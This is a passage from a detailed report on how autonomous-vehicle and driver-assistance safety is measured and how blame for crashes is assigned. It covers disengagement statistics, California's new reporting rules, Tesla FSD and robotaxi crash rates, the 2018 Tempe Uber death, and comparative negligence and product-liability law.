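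More miles would not have fixed the ranking, because the figure also depends on the test drivers, the streets and how the company interprets the rule. Suppose that over 100,000 miles, a fleet's software makes 10 mistakes that would cause a crash, and the test drivers catch all of them. The drivers also take over 10 times when the software would have driven safely without them.

| Same software, 100,000 miles | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
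|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 5,000 |
| Test drivers take over 40 times as a precaution, not 10 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Streets with three times as many difficult situations | 60 | 1,667 |
| Company reports only the takeovers it later judges necessary | 10 | 10,000 |

The best and worst figures differ sixfold, even though the software is identical. A company could also improve its ranking through bad practice, by telling its test drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

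Early researchers had little data beyond disengagement reports. *Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2016 analysis of California's first reports, found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control. Their reaction times lengthened as they covered more miles, possibly because they had come to trust the system. Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over about 1.1 million miles, or roughly 127 disengagements per accident. They traced 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning parts of the software. Both studies relied on the companies' own descriptions and cover software that is long out of date.

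### What if nobody had taken over?

A disengagement report doesn't record what would have happened if the human had not intervened. If a test driver brakes for a pedestrian, the takeover looks the same whether the AI was about to brake half a second later or had not seen the pedestrian at all.

Some companies try to fill this gap with simulation. They rebuild the scene from the car's sensor recordings, remove the test driver's steering and braking, and let the software keep driving from the moment of the takeover. They then check whether the simulated car hits anything.

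Google's first California report covered about 424,000 miles up to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the system had detected a fault in itself, and in the other 69 a test driver had taken over for safety. Google replayed the 69 and concluded that its car would have hit something in 13 of them without the takeover. That makes one disengagement every 1,240 miles but one predicted contact every 32,600 miles.

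The prediction depends on how other people would have reacted to the AI, which might differ from how they reacted in the recording, when the test driver was controlling the car. A simulation that keeps them on a fixed course, as the Chandler studies did, may predict too many collisions, while one that assumes they are all alert will predict too few. The company chooses which assumption to use and, as in Chandler, is testing its own software.

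Simulation is still much better than ignoring the takeovers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers about 6.1 million miles, driven mostly with test drivers. Of its 47 collisions, 29 happened only in simulation, so counting only real collisions would have missed more than 60% of the total. California never required companies to simulate the outcomes, so outsiders could not compare companies this way.

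### California's new measures

The DMV had first planned to keep disengagement reports and ask for more detail. In California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied the revised draft of December 2025, it accepted the companies' argument for replacing them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* sets out that argument. Test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, so of the measures on offer, disengagements have the weakest link with safety. Companies testing in the state must now report four other things:

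- System failures, in cars with a test driver. These are cases in which the test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving.
- Immobilizations, in driverless cars. The company gives the place, the speed limit and whether a human had to drive the car, on the spot or remotely.
- Hard braking, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second.
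- Miles driven each month, separately for testing with and without a driver.

This reporting begins 120 days after the rules take effect. Counted from their adoption on 28 April 2026, that period ended on 26 August.

System failures should be a cleaner measure than disengagements, because a test driver who takes over to park no longer adds to the count. But the definition may leave out the most important mistakes. Suppose every sensor and computer is working, the AI misjudges where a cyclist is heading, and the test driver brakes. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safety required the takeover, but under the new rule a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV lists "actions of other road users" among the possible causes of a failure, which suggests that it expects companies to report some of these cases. But the company still decides what counts as a failure,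 and it has a reason to define the term narrowly, because it must submit a year of these reports when it applies to expand its driverless testing.

The hard-braking reports are the most promising addition for studying failures that arise between the AI and other people, because a robotaxi may brake needlessly many times before anyone runs into it. The reports will show what kind of object the car was braking for, so the state can distinguish braking for a child from braking for a plastic bag. With mileage data, it can also calculate how often each company's cars brake needlessly.

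But the 35 mph threshold leaves out a lot of city driving, including the slow streets where many of Waymo's crashes happened. The DMV says unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads, and that a lower threshold would have produced many reports of cars braking sensibly. The DMV also dropped a requirement to explain what led to each event, because companies said reviewing events by hand was too much work. None of the listed details concerns the vehicle behind, whose driver is at risk of a rear-end crash.

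Ranking fleets by how often they brake hard could also easily mislead. A car that stops sharply for a child who runs into the road has done well, and a fleet that drives near schools will do this more often than one that drives near offices.

Immobilization reports cover another way a robotaxi can endanger people without touching them. They ought to include cases like the Waymo that stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, but they might not, because the state's definition refers to manual intervention and that car later drove away by itself.

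Police can now also send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car commits a moving violation, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. This gives AI drivers something closer to a human's record of traffic tickets. The mileage reports may be even more useful, because NHTSA refused to collect mileage nationally. If California publishes its figures, researchers could calculate crash rates for companies that have kept their mileage private.

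### Who was driving when it crashed?

Far more people supervise Level 2 systems in their own cars than work as test drivers, and the same problem affects the crash counts for these systems. If a system steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel half a second before impact, a human is driving at the moment of the crash. A count of crashes with the system switched on would leave this one out, although the system caused it.

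Analysts handle this with an attribution window, which means they count a crash if the system was in use at any point during a set period before impact. The federal Standing General Order sets the window at 30 seconds. Tesla uses five seconds for the crash rates it publishes for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that can steer, brake and navigate on most roads. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds and 870 metres in 30.

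Federal data on Level 4 cars show how much the choice can matter. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation by NHTSA staff, sorts 1,437 light-vehicle crashes by whether a safety driver was aboard and whether the system was still on at impact. About 400 of the cars had a safety driver. In roughly a third of those, the system was off at impact, usually because the driver had deliberately switched it off.

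In same-direction sideswipes and low-speed crashes, such as those involving reversing, the automated car was also more often the striking vehicle when the system had been switched off before impact. It was the striking vehicle in 13 of 45 of these crashes (29%) with the system off, compared with 15 of 459 (3%) with it on. Safety drivers may take over when the car is about to hit something, or they may take over for awkward manoeuvres and then make mistakes of their own. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but excluding every crash with the system off would remove many of those in which the test car hit someone else.

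A takeover just before impact should therefore count against the system. It is harder to say how long before impact a takeover should still count. Tesla says its five-second window allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that drivers can need much longer to respond to an unexpected danger. Tesla applies a similar rule when it scores its customers' own driving. Its *Safety Score* page excludes the five seconds after a driver switches the system off, while its Canadian page, *Safety Score Beta*, excludes three.

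A long window also has a drawback, since it can include crashes the software did not cause. For example, a driver might switch the system off to leave a freeway and then run into someone on the exit ramp 25 seconds later. A company could settle much of the argument by publishing its crash counts for windows of 5, 10 and 30 seconds. If the totals were nearly the same, the choice of window would make little difference.

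### Easy roads and careful owners

Drivers choose when to use a Level 2 system, and they tend to choose easy roads. This can make a system look safer even if it has no effect on safety.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, measured how road type biased the comparison in Tesla's crash reports from mid-2018 to early 2021. In those reports, cars using Autopilot, Tesla's earlier Level 2 system, had a crash rate 43% lower on average than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. But 93% of Autopilot miles, compared with 30% of the manual miles, were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. In a large study that recorded ordinary drivers in their own cars, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

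These numbers are enough to show the size of the effect. Set the crash rate on freeways at 1 and the rate elsewhere at 2.01, for both kinds of driving:

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Manual: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Autopilot would appear 37% safer than manual driving even if there were no difference in how the cars were driven. When Goodall adjusted each quarter's figures for road type, Autopilot's average advantage fell from 43% to 10%. In two of the 11 quarters, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the manual rate.

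Comparisons between Tesla drivers and the general public need to account for age. In a 2018 survey, under 1% of Tesla owners were younger than 25, compared with 12% of American licence holders. Drivers under 25 crashed at about twice the average rate. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment has little effect on the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, since similar people were doing both.

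Goodall's data on road use came from only 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, driven largely around Boston, so the 10% is a rough estimate. It also covers a system that people used almost entirely on freeways, so it doesn't apply to FSD, which handles city streets as well.

### Tesla's current figures

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* claims "7x fewer major and minor collisions" for its customers. Most of that factor comes from the choice of benchmark. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* reports Tesla figures of 5.1 million miles per major collision for cars using FSD, 2.3 million for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, and 699,000 for American drivers in general. The first figure is 7.3 times the last. But Teslas driven by hand, which are newer than the average car and have different owners, already went 3.3 times as far per major collision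 as the average driver. Switching FSD on accounts for at most the remaining factor of 2.2, or about 55% fewer major collisions per mile.

Tesla has since published a better comparison in *Article 39*, its evidence for approval in Europe. It compares FSD with manually driven Teslas on each class of road in North America in 2025. The highway figure comes from EVWire, a newsletter that summarised the same evidence.

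| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per mile with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 69% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 50% lower |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 40% lower |

Each row compares driving on the same class of road, so road type can't explain these reductions as it explained most of Autopilot's. But Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it calls the results associations, not proof of cause. When a driver takes over in heavy rain or before a difficult left turn, the riskier miles that follow count as manual driving. The FSD figures also come only from cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group includes any Tesla with active safety features.

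Koopman concludes that the figures Tesla published in November 2025 show nothing useful about FSD's safety. Koopman objects that Tesla can miss the worst crashes when the impact destroys the equipment that reports them, and that it leaves out crashes in which a car needs a tow but no airbag or similar device goes off. Both problems distort the comparison with American drivers in general, but they should largely cancel when FSD is compared with other Teslas, unless FSD's crashes differ in kind. The objections about the short attribution window and the easy miles are stronger, because both favour FSD over manual driving in the same car and so don't cancel.

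Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD and its driver together. Suppose a system makes a potentially fatal mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches all but one in 1,000. The pair will have one potentially fatal crash per million miles. Now suppose an update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 100. The pair will still have one crash per million miles, although the software is ten times better and the supervision ten times worse. Tesla partly accepts this point in its European evidence, where it attributes the low collision rates to driver monitoring and human takeovers as well as to the software. The rates may be a fair reason to use FSD under supervision, but they don't measure how it would drive alone.

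The same evidence includes about 793,000 miles that Tesla's engineers supervised in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". This result adds little because manually driven Teslas in America have one major collision per 2.3 million miles, a rate that would produce only about a third of a collision over that distance. Tesla also decided which collisions were due to FSD.

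Critics' raw crash counts are also hard to interpret. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in heavily redacted federal records. The deaths deserve investigation, but increased use alone would have raised the totals, since Tesla's FSD mileage in North America grew about 4.5 times between 2024 and 2025.

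*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have been growing faster than mileage. Part of that could come from a change in where people use FSD. City roads went from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If city miles are about three times as risky as highway miles, as Tesla's own benchmark for American drivers implies, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% with no change in the driving. The mix of roads, which once made Autopilot look safer than it was, now makes FSD's record over time look slightly worse. Even if FSD were getting worse, that would not make it less safe than human drivers, which is what the newsletter's title claims.

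### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis began with safety monitors in the front seat, and the company started to remove them in January 2026. Electrek reported 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026 and put this at about four times the human rate in similar conditions. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The total rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles. If only 22% of the crashes were possibly police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, the rate for those would be about 3.9 per million, close to the 3.5 for human drivers in Austin. The true share may be higher than 22%, because the federal order has since excluded some of the most minor crashes.

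Comparing Tesla with another robotaxi company avoids much of this difficulty, because both report crashes under the same order. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of Tesla's driverless cars over nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026, or just over 12 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 5.6 per million between June 2025 and April 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for Tesla's rate runs from about 8 to 18. But the two fleets drive in different places, and a count of all reported crashes doesn't show whether Tesla's were as serious as Waymo's.

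Motorhead found that a remote worker was steering the robotaxi in five of these crashes, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself before the remote driver took control. Tesla reported the automated system as engaged in all five. Blaming the software for the remote driver's steering would be wrong, but leaving the crashes out would hide the times the software got stuck. A fair count would keep them in the service's record and mark them as remotely driven. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a remote driver at the controls.

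Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, has too short a record to judge. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) gives eight crashes in the service's first two months, but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 cars. In October 2026, it began to assess a petition alleging that these cars speed in active school zones. The petition does not allege any crashes.

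### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the road.

The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the system off. The crudest rule for assigning crashes, based only on who was in control at impact, would therefore count this as a crash by a human driver.

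The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its test drivers and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

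The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers.

The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part, because Vasquez had some control over the outcome. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a system that rarely needed help, and had relied on that person to make up for software that could not handle someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Even if Vasquez was careless, Uber's decisions made carelessness more likely and more dangerous.

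Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, note that India's motor vehicle law assumes there is always a human driver, and that the person supervising a self-driving car would probably have to disprove responsibility after a crash.

By contrast, safety statistics can credit the AI when a human supervisor catches its mistake, because there is no crash and the miles count towards the system's good record. If the supervisor misses the mistake, the company can blame the human who was supposed to be watching. A company that takes credit for the supervised miles should accept a share of the blame for the crashes. The jury in Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, assigned Tesla part of the blame.

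## How does comparative negligence divide blame?

The Benavides jury could put part of the blame on Tesla because most American states let juries divide fault for an injury by percentage. A percentage is more detailed than the labels researchers give to crashes, such as "primary contributor", so it might be useful in a safety statistic. For example, if a jury puts 20% of the fault on a robotaxi company, the crash might count as a fifth of a crash against the AI. Whether that makes sense depends on what the percentages mean and how people arrive at them.

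### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. An injured person who sues for it, the claimant, has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care, as drivers do to other people on the road.
- Breach: the defendant did not act as a reasonably careful person would have in the same situation.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of result.
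- Damage: the claimant suffered an actual loss.

A driver who reads a phone for a mile and hits nobody has been careless, but nobody can sue, so findings of negligence cover only careless driving that ends in harm.

The claimant may have been careless too. Courts have dealt with this in very different ways over the past two centuries.

### From a complete bar to proportional shares

One evening in the early 1800s, a man riding through Derby, England, as fast as his horse could go hit a pole and fell. A householder making repairs had put the pole across part of the road, and there was still enough light to see it from 100 yards away. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), the Court of King's Bench held that the rider could recover nothing, even if the householder was at fault, because a careful rider would have avoided the pole. Lawyers came to call this rule contributory negligence. Under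 it, a claimant whose own carelessness contributed to the harm, however slightly, gets no damages.

The rule grew out of older ideas about causation. *The Development of the Concept of Contributory Negligence in English Common Law* (Van Dongen and Verdam, 2016) describes a case from 1470 in which cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land. The court blamed the neighbour's failure to secure the land and rejected the whole claim. Judges looked for the one cause that mattered in law, so they had no reason to divide the loss.

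The bar was harsh, and judges soon made exceptions. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a man had illegally left his donkey on the highway with its legs tied, and a wagon going at a "smartish" pace ran over it. The owner won because the wagon driver could still have avoided the donkey by taking reasonable care. This became the last clear chance rule, under which a careless claimant recovers in full if the defendant had the last chance to prevent the harm.

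In both cases, the party with the later chance to avoid the collision bore the whole loss. In the terms used for traffic conflicts, that party was the responder and the other was the initiator. Goudkamp and Klar, in *Apportionment of Damages for Contributory Negligence*, object that the exception kept the original rule's basic fault, because one party still bore the whole loss when both had contributed to it. They think juries probably ignored the rules and quietly divided the damages. They also say that most common-law countries replaced the bar by statute in the first half of the twentieth century mainly because motor vehicles spread and more people were hurt in crashes.

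California kept the contributory negligence rule until its Supreme Court decided *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* in 1975. Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic. A taxi going about 30 mph entered the intersection on a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found that the taxi's speed was unsafe, but also that Li had turned when the taxi was dangerously close, so she got nothing.

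The state's supreme court replaced the bar with comparative negligence, which reduces a claimant's damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault. It also abolished last clear chance. A jury that can divide the loss no longer has to decide the whole case on whether one driver had a late opportunity to brake.

### One crash under four rules

California adopted the "pure" form, which lets claimants recover something even if they were mostly at fault. Most states adopted a modified form, which bars recovery above a cut-off of around 50% fault. Supporters of the cut-off say that nobody should collect from a person who was less to blame. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, answer that a less blameworthy defendant already pays less. They also note that between 1969 and 1984, courts chose the pure form in 10 of the 11 states where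 courts introduced comparative negligence, while legislatures, which insurers lobbied, chose a modified form in 22 of 26.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a driver following too closely hits it. The driver suffers $100,000 in damages and sues the robotaxi company, and the jury divides all the fault between the driver and the company.

| Rule | Driver 50% at fault receives | Driver 60% at fault receives |
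|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified: nothing if more than half at fault | $50,000 | $0 |
| Modified: nothing if half or more at fault | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

*Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba, 2020) lists each state's rule as of April 2019. Twelve states used the pure form, 23 barred recovery by claimants more than 50% at fault, and ten barred it at 50% or more. South Dakota allowed recovery only if the claimant's negligence was slight by comparison. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia kept the complete bar. Some states have since changed their rules. Florida, for example, dropped the pure form in 2023.

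Four of these jurisdictions matter for Waymo's record. California and Arizona were on the pure list, Texas barred recovery for claimants more than 50% to blame, and Georgia barred it for those 50% or more to blame. A driver who was 50% to blame could recover half the loss in San Francisco, Phoenix or Austin, but nothing in Atlanta. A driver who was 60% to blame would also recover nothing in Austin.

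The cut-off can also let one side recover damages while barring the other. Suppose the robotaxi needs $20,000 of repairs and the company countersues the driver. If the driver is 60% at fault, the company can recover $12,000 under every rule except the complete bar. Under either modified rule, the driver pays that $12,000 and recovers nothing for their own much larger loss, although the company was 40% to blame for it.

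### When one party cannot pay

The amount a company pays can differ even more from its share of the fault when there are several defendants. Suppose a third driver, with no insurance or money, helped cause the same crash by cutting in. The jury puts 20% of the fault on the injured driver, 30% on the company and 50% on the third driver. After the deduction for their own share, the injured driver can recover $80,000 of the $100,000.

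Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the company pays $30,000 and the injured driver does not recover the other $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the injured driver can collect the full $80,000 from the company, whose own claim against the third driver is worthless.

Some states take a middle course and reallocate the uncollectable share among the remaining parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) find in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that American law usually reallocates it in proportion to those parties' fault. Here the company's fault is 30% and the other remaining party's is 20%, so the company takes on three-fifths of the missing $50,000 and pays $60,000 in all.

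The company's fault is 30% throughout, but its bill ranges from $30,000 to $80,000. Best and Donohue cite a more extreme real case, a 1987 Florida judgment that made Walt Disney World liable for 86% of a claimant's loss although it was found 1% to blame. A safety statistic based on payments would partly measure how much money the other defendants had.

### What the percentage measures

The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, gives juries two main factors to consider. One is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew about the danger or was indifferent to it. The other is the strength of the causal link between that conduct and the harm. A driver who tailgates on purpose would normally get a larger share of the blame than one who briefly misjudges the gap.

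Lawyers disagree about whether it makes sense to compare how much each party caused the harm. Goudkamp and Klar accept that a court can compare how far each party fell short of reasonable care, but they argue that nobody has explained what it means for one cause to be stronger than another when the harm would not have happened without both. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, argues that courts can compare causes, partly by considering how else events might have gone.

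Either way, the percentage does not measure each party's physical contribution to the crash. The collision would have been avoided if the robotaxi had not braked for the bag, or if the driver had kept a proper distance. Each party's conduct was necessary, so there is no physical basis for a 60–40 split. A truck's greater momentum does not increase its share of the fault either.

A 40% share is the company's portion of the blame, not the probability that it caused the crash. Before assigning a share, the jury must decide, on the balance of the evidence, that the company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the harm. If the jury is only 60% sure of this but thinks nobody else was careless, the company's share is 100%.

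The percentage can also measure responsibility for the injury instead of the collision. Votruba gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits a woman who was not wearing a seat belt. This didn't cause the crash, but some states let a jury consider whether it made her injuries worse. If a robotaxi had run the light in one of those states, the company might be 100% responsible for the injuries of a passenger who wore a belt and 80% responsible for those of one who didn't, even though the AI made the same mistake.

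### How consistently do people assign percentages?

The Supreme Court of California admitted that fixing a percentage "can become a matter of perplexity in the face of hard facts". Votruba tested how much people differ by giving 210 American adults the same short account of a crash, in which a man speeding on a wet, foggy road hits a bus that has run out of fuel and partly blocks the lane. Those who thought the man was negligent assigned him 63% of the responsibility on average, but their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. About a quarter gave him less than half. Nearly four-fifths chose a multiple of ten, so most people don't attempt the precision needed for a rule that separates 50% from 51%.

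The study probably exaggerates how much juries differ. Participants could also blame the weather, luck and other factors, which took 19% of the responsibility on average. They answered alone, whereas jurors hear evidence and have to reach a decision together. But appeal courts seldom change a jury's percentages, so differences between juries usually go uncorrected.

People seem to agree more on who was more to blame than on how much more. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a chatbot that leaked a manuscript. The jurors also said whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and was able to do so. When jurors rated one party above another on these questions, they gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if they had assigned percentages at random. When they rated two parties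 equally, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.

In the same experiment, 36% of participants put some of the fault on the AI itself, which cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. When the researchers ruled this out, some of that fault went to the AI's user or the injured person in 71 of 97 judgments, instead of all going to the company that deployed the AI. Much of that came from participants scaling up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the user or the injured person took on more than scaling would explain. If juries treat robotaxis the same way, the company's percentage of fault will understate how much they blame the AI's driving.

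The legal rule may also influence the percentages of fault that juries assign. Best and Donohue studied 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005 in negligence cases of all kinds, comparing states with pure comparative negligence to states where claimants more than 50% at fault recover nothing.

| Claimant's share of fault | Findings in pure states | Findings in modified states |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
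| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

They conclude that juries in modified states lower some claimants' percentages of fault so that they can still recover something. Another explanation is that people who were mostly at fault don't sue in those states. That must account for part of the gap, but if it were the only cause, the other three rows would all rise by the same proportion, about 18%. The 40–49% row would then be about 14% instead of 19.5%, and the top row would be 59% instead of 52%. The extra findings are just below the cut-off, as they would be if sympathetic juries were lowering the percentages.

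Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors who learned about a cut-off rarely changed a party's percentage of blame enough to cross it. But these jurors had given their percentages before they heard the rule, and may have wanted to be consistent. Real juries in most states with modified comparative negligence know the rule before they decide.

Comparable evidence on insurers, who assess fault in claims that never reach a jury, seems to be lacking.

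### Counting crashes by share of fault

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has ten crashes, and the AI's share of the fault is 20% in each. A fault-weighted count adds up the shares:

10 × 0.20 = 2 crashes

If we counted only the cases where the AI was mainly at fault, none of the ten would count against it, whereas all ten would if we counted any fault, much as a count of liability claims does. The weighted count falls between these and uses more of the information. It would also include the needlessly sharp braking, which is left out when only the main cause is recorded.

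Weighting also avoids counting the same crash twice. The shares in each crash add up to one, so if drivers bear all the fault, their shares total the number of crashes. This gives a human benchmark without anyone having to assign fault in the human crashes. At the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, the average driver's fault-weighted rate is at most 1.9. The actual rate is somewhat lower because pedestrians, cyclists and others bear some of the fault.

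If the fleet drove 5 million miles, its crash involvement rate is 2 per million, or 0.61 times the human rate of 3.3. Its fault-weighted rate is 0.4 per million, or about 0.21 times the human fault-weighted rate. The AI is in fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and bears a smaller share of the blame for them.

When shares are added up over a large fleet's record, random disagreement between the people who assign them mostly cancels out, although biases don't. If their answers varied as much as in Votruba's study, and independently from crash to crash, the total of 2 would have a standard error of about 0.8, or 40%. For 1,000 crashes and a total of 200, the standard error would be about 8, or 4%.

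### Why legal percentages make poor weights

State rules are one source of bias. A jury that would find a claimant 55% at fault in California might choose 50% in Texas so that the claim isn't barred, which would raise the company's share from 45% to 50% with no change in the AI's driving. In Virginia, a court that finds the claimant even slightly careless can reject the claim without working out the company's share. A company's record could therefore change because it expanded into new states.

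Most crashes would have no percentage of fault to use. Best and Donohue started with 16,932 civil cases and found only 902 with a figure for the claimant's negligence, although many of the others were contract or property disputes. When a case settles, the percentage can't be inferred from the payment. A $40,000 settlement of a $100,000 loss could mean that both sides expected a jury to put 40% of the fault on the company, that they saw an 80% chance of the jury putting 50% on it, or that they saw a 40% chance of the company having to pay for the whole loss.

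Even complete and consistent fault percentages would not measure the AI's driving alone, because each one compares the AI with the other party in that crash. Suppose an AI brakes for no reason ten times and someone runs into it each time. If the drivers behind were following slightly too closely, juries might put half the fault on the company, for a weighted count of 5. If they were drunk, juries might put only 10% on it, for a count of 1, even though the AI drove just as badly. Reckless human drivers can therefore lower an AI's share of the fault while raising its crash involvement rate.

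The percentage of fault also doesn't show what a typical human driver would have done in the AI's place. If someone runs a red light and hits a robotaxi that could have braked in time, a jury might put 5% of the fault on the company, even if most human drivers would have avoided the crash. A fleet with 40 crashes like that has a weighted count of 2, the same as the fleet with ten crashes at 20%, despite being in four times as many crashes. A report that uses the weighted count would also need to give the unweighted rate of crash involvement.

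Researchers who want the extra detail could assign shares of fault themselves instead of taking them from courts. A panel could judge AI and human crashes by the same written instructions, without knowing which vehicle an AI was driving. Since people rank fault more reliably than they measure it, a short scale such as none, minor, equal and major would probably lose little information. Teoh and colleagues did something similar when they labeled contributors "primary" or "possible", but only for crashes involving automated cars.

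## How does the law judge fault when the driver is software?

Before a jury can assign a robotaxi company 40% of the fault for a crash, it has to decide that the company or its software did something wrong. With a human driver, jurors compare what the driver did with what a reasonably careful person would have done. But software can't be sued, and the people who wrote it weren't driving, so an injured person has to sue a company. Courts usually hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, not for conduct at the time of a crash.

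Congress has passed no statute on who pays when a self-driving car crashes, so American courts apply state law. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says liability may shift from drivers to manufacturers, software developers, fleet operators and parts suppliers. It also reports that courts increasingly treat the automated driving system as a product, like brakes or an airbag.

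### Careless driving and defective products

*Automatorts* (Talley, 2019), a preliminary paper on the economics of accident law, describes negligence as failing to take a precaution when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of taking it. A driver must therefore slow down outside a school at drop-off time, but need not drive everywhere at walking pace.

Product liability grew out of contract law, which usually let an injured person claim only against whoever had sold them the product. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) helped to change that. New York's highest court let a man sue Buick after a defective wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer.

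A claimant can allege a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor in one car, or a design defect, which every car of that type shares. A claimant can also allege that the maker failed to warn of a danger. An AI's driving mistake is usually a question of design, because the same software would probably make the same mistake in any car in the fleet.

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal in Benavides v. Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

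Lawyers call this strict liability because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. In practice, the risk-utility test still uses much of the reasoning found in negligence, but applies it to an engineer's decision instead of a driver's.

Talley argues that it only makes sense to apply that reasoning at the design stage, because an algorithm can't decide to take more care while driving. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, for example, Uber had cut the number of lidar units (laser sensors) on its test cars from seven to one. Whether that was reasonable depends on what Uber knew when it chose the sensors.

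Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that the software, which they call a "computer driver", should avoid negligent driving. They define negligence by the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. On this view, we can ask whether an AI drove carelessly regardless of what its engineers were thinking.

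### One crash, two lawsuits

Suppose again that a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a driver following too closely rear-ends it. The driver is hurt and sues the company.

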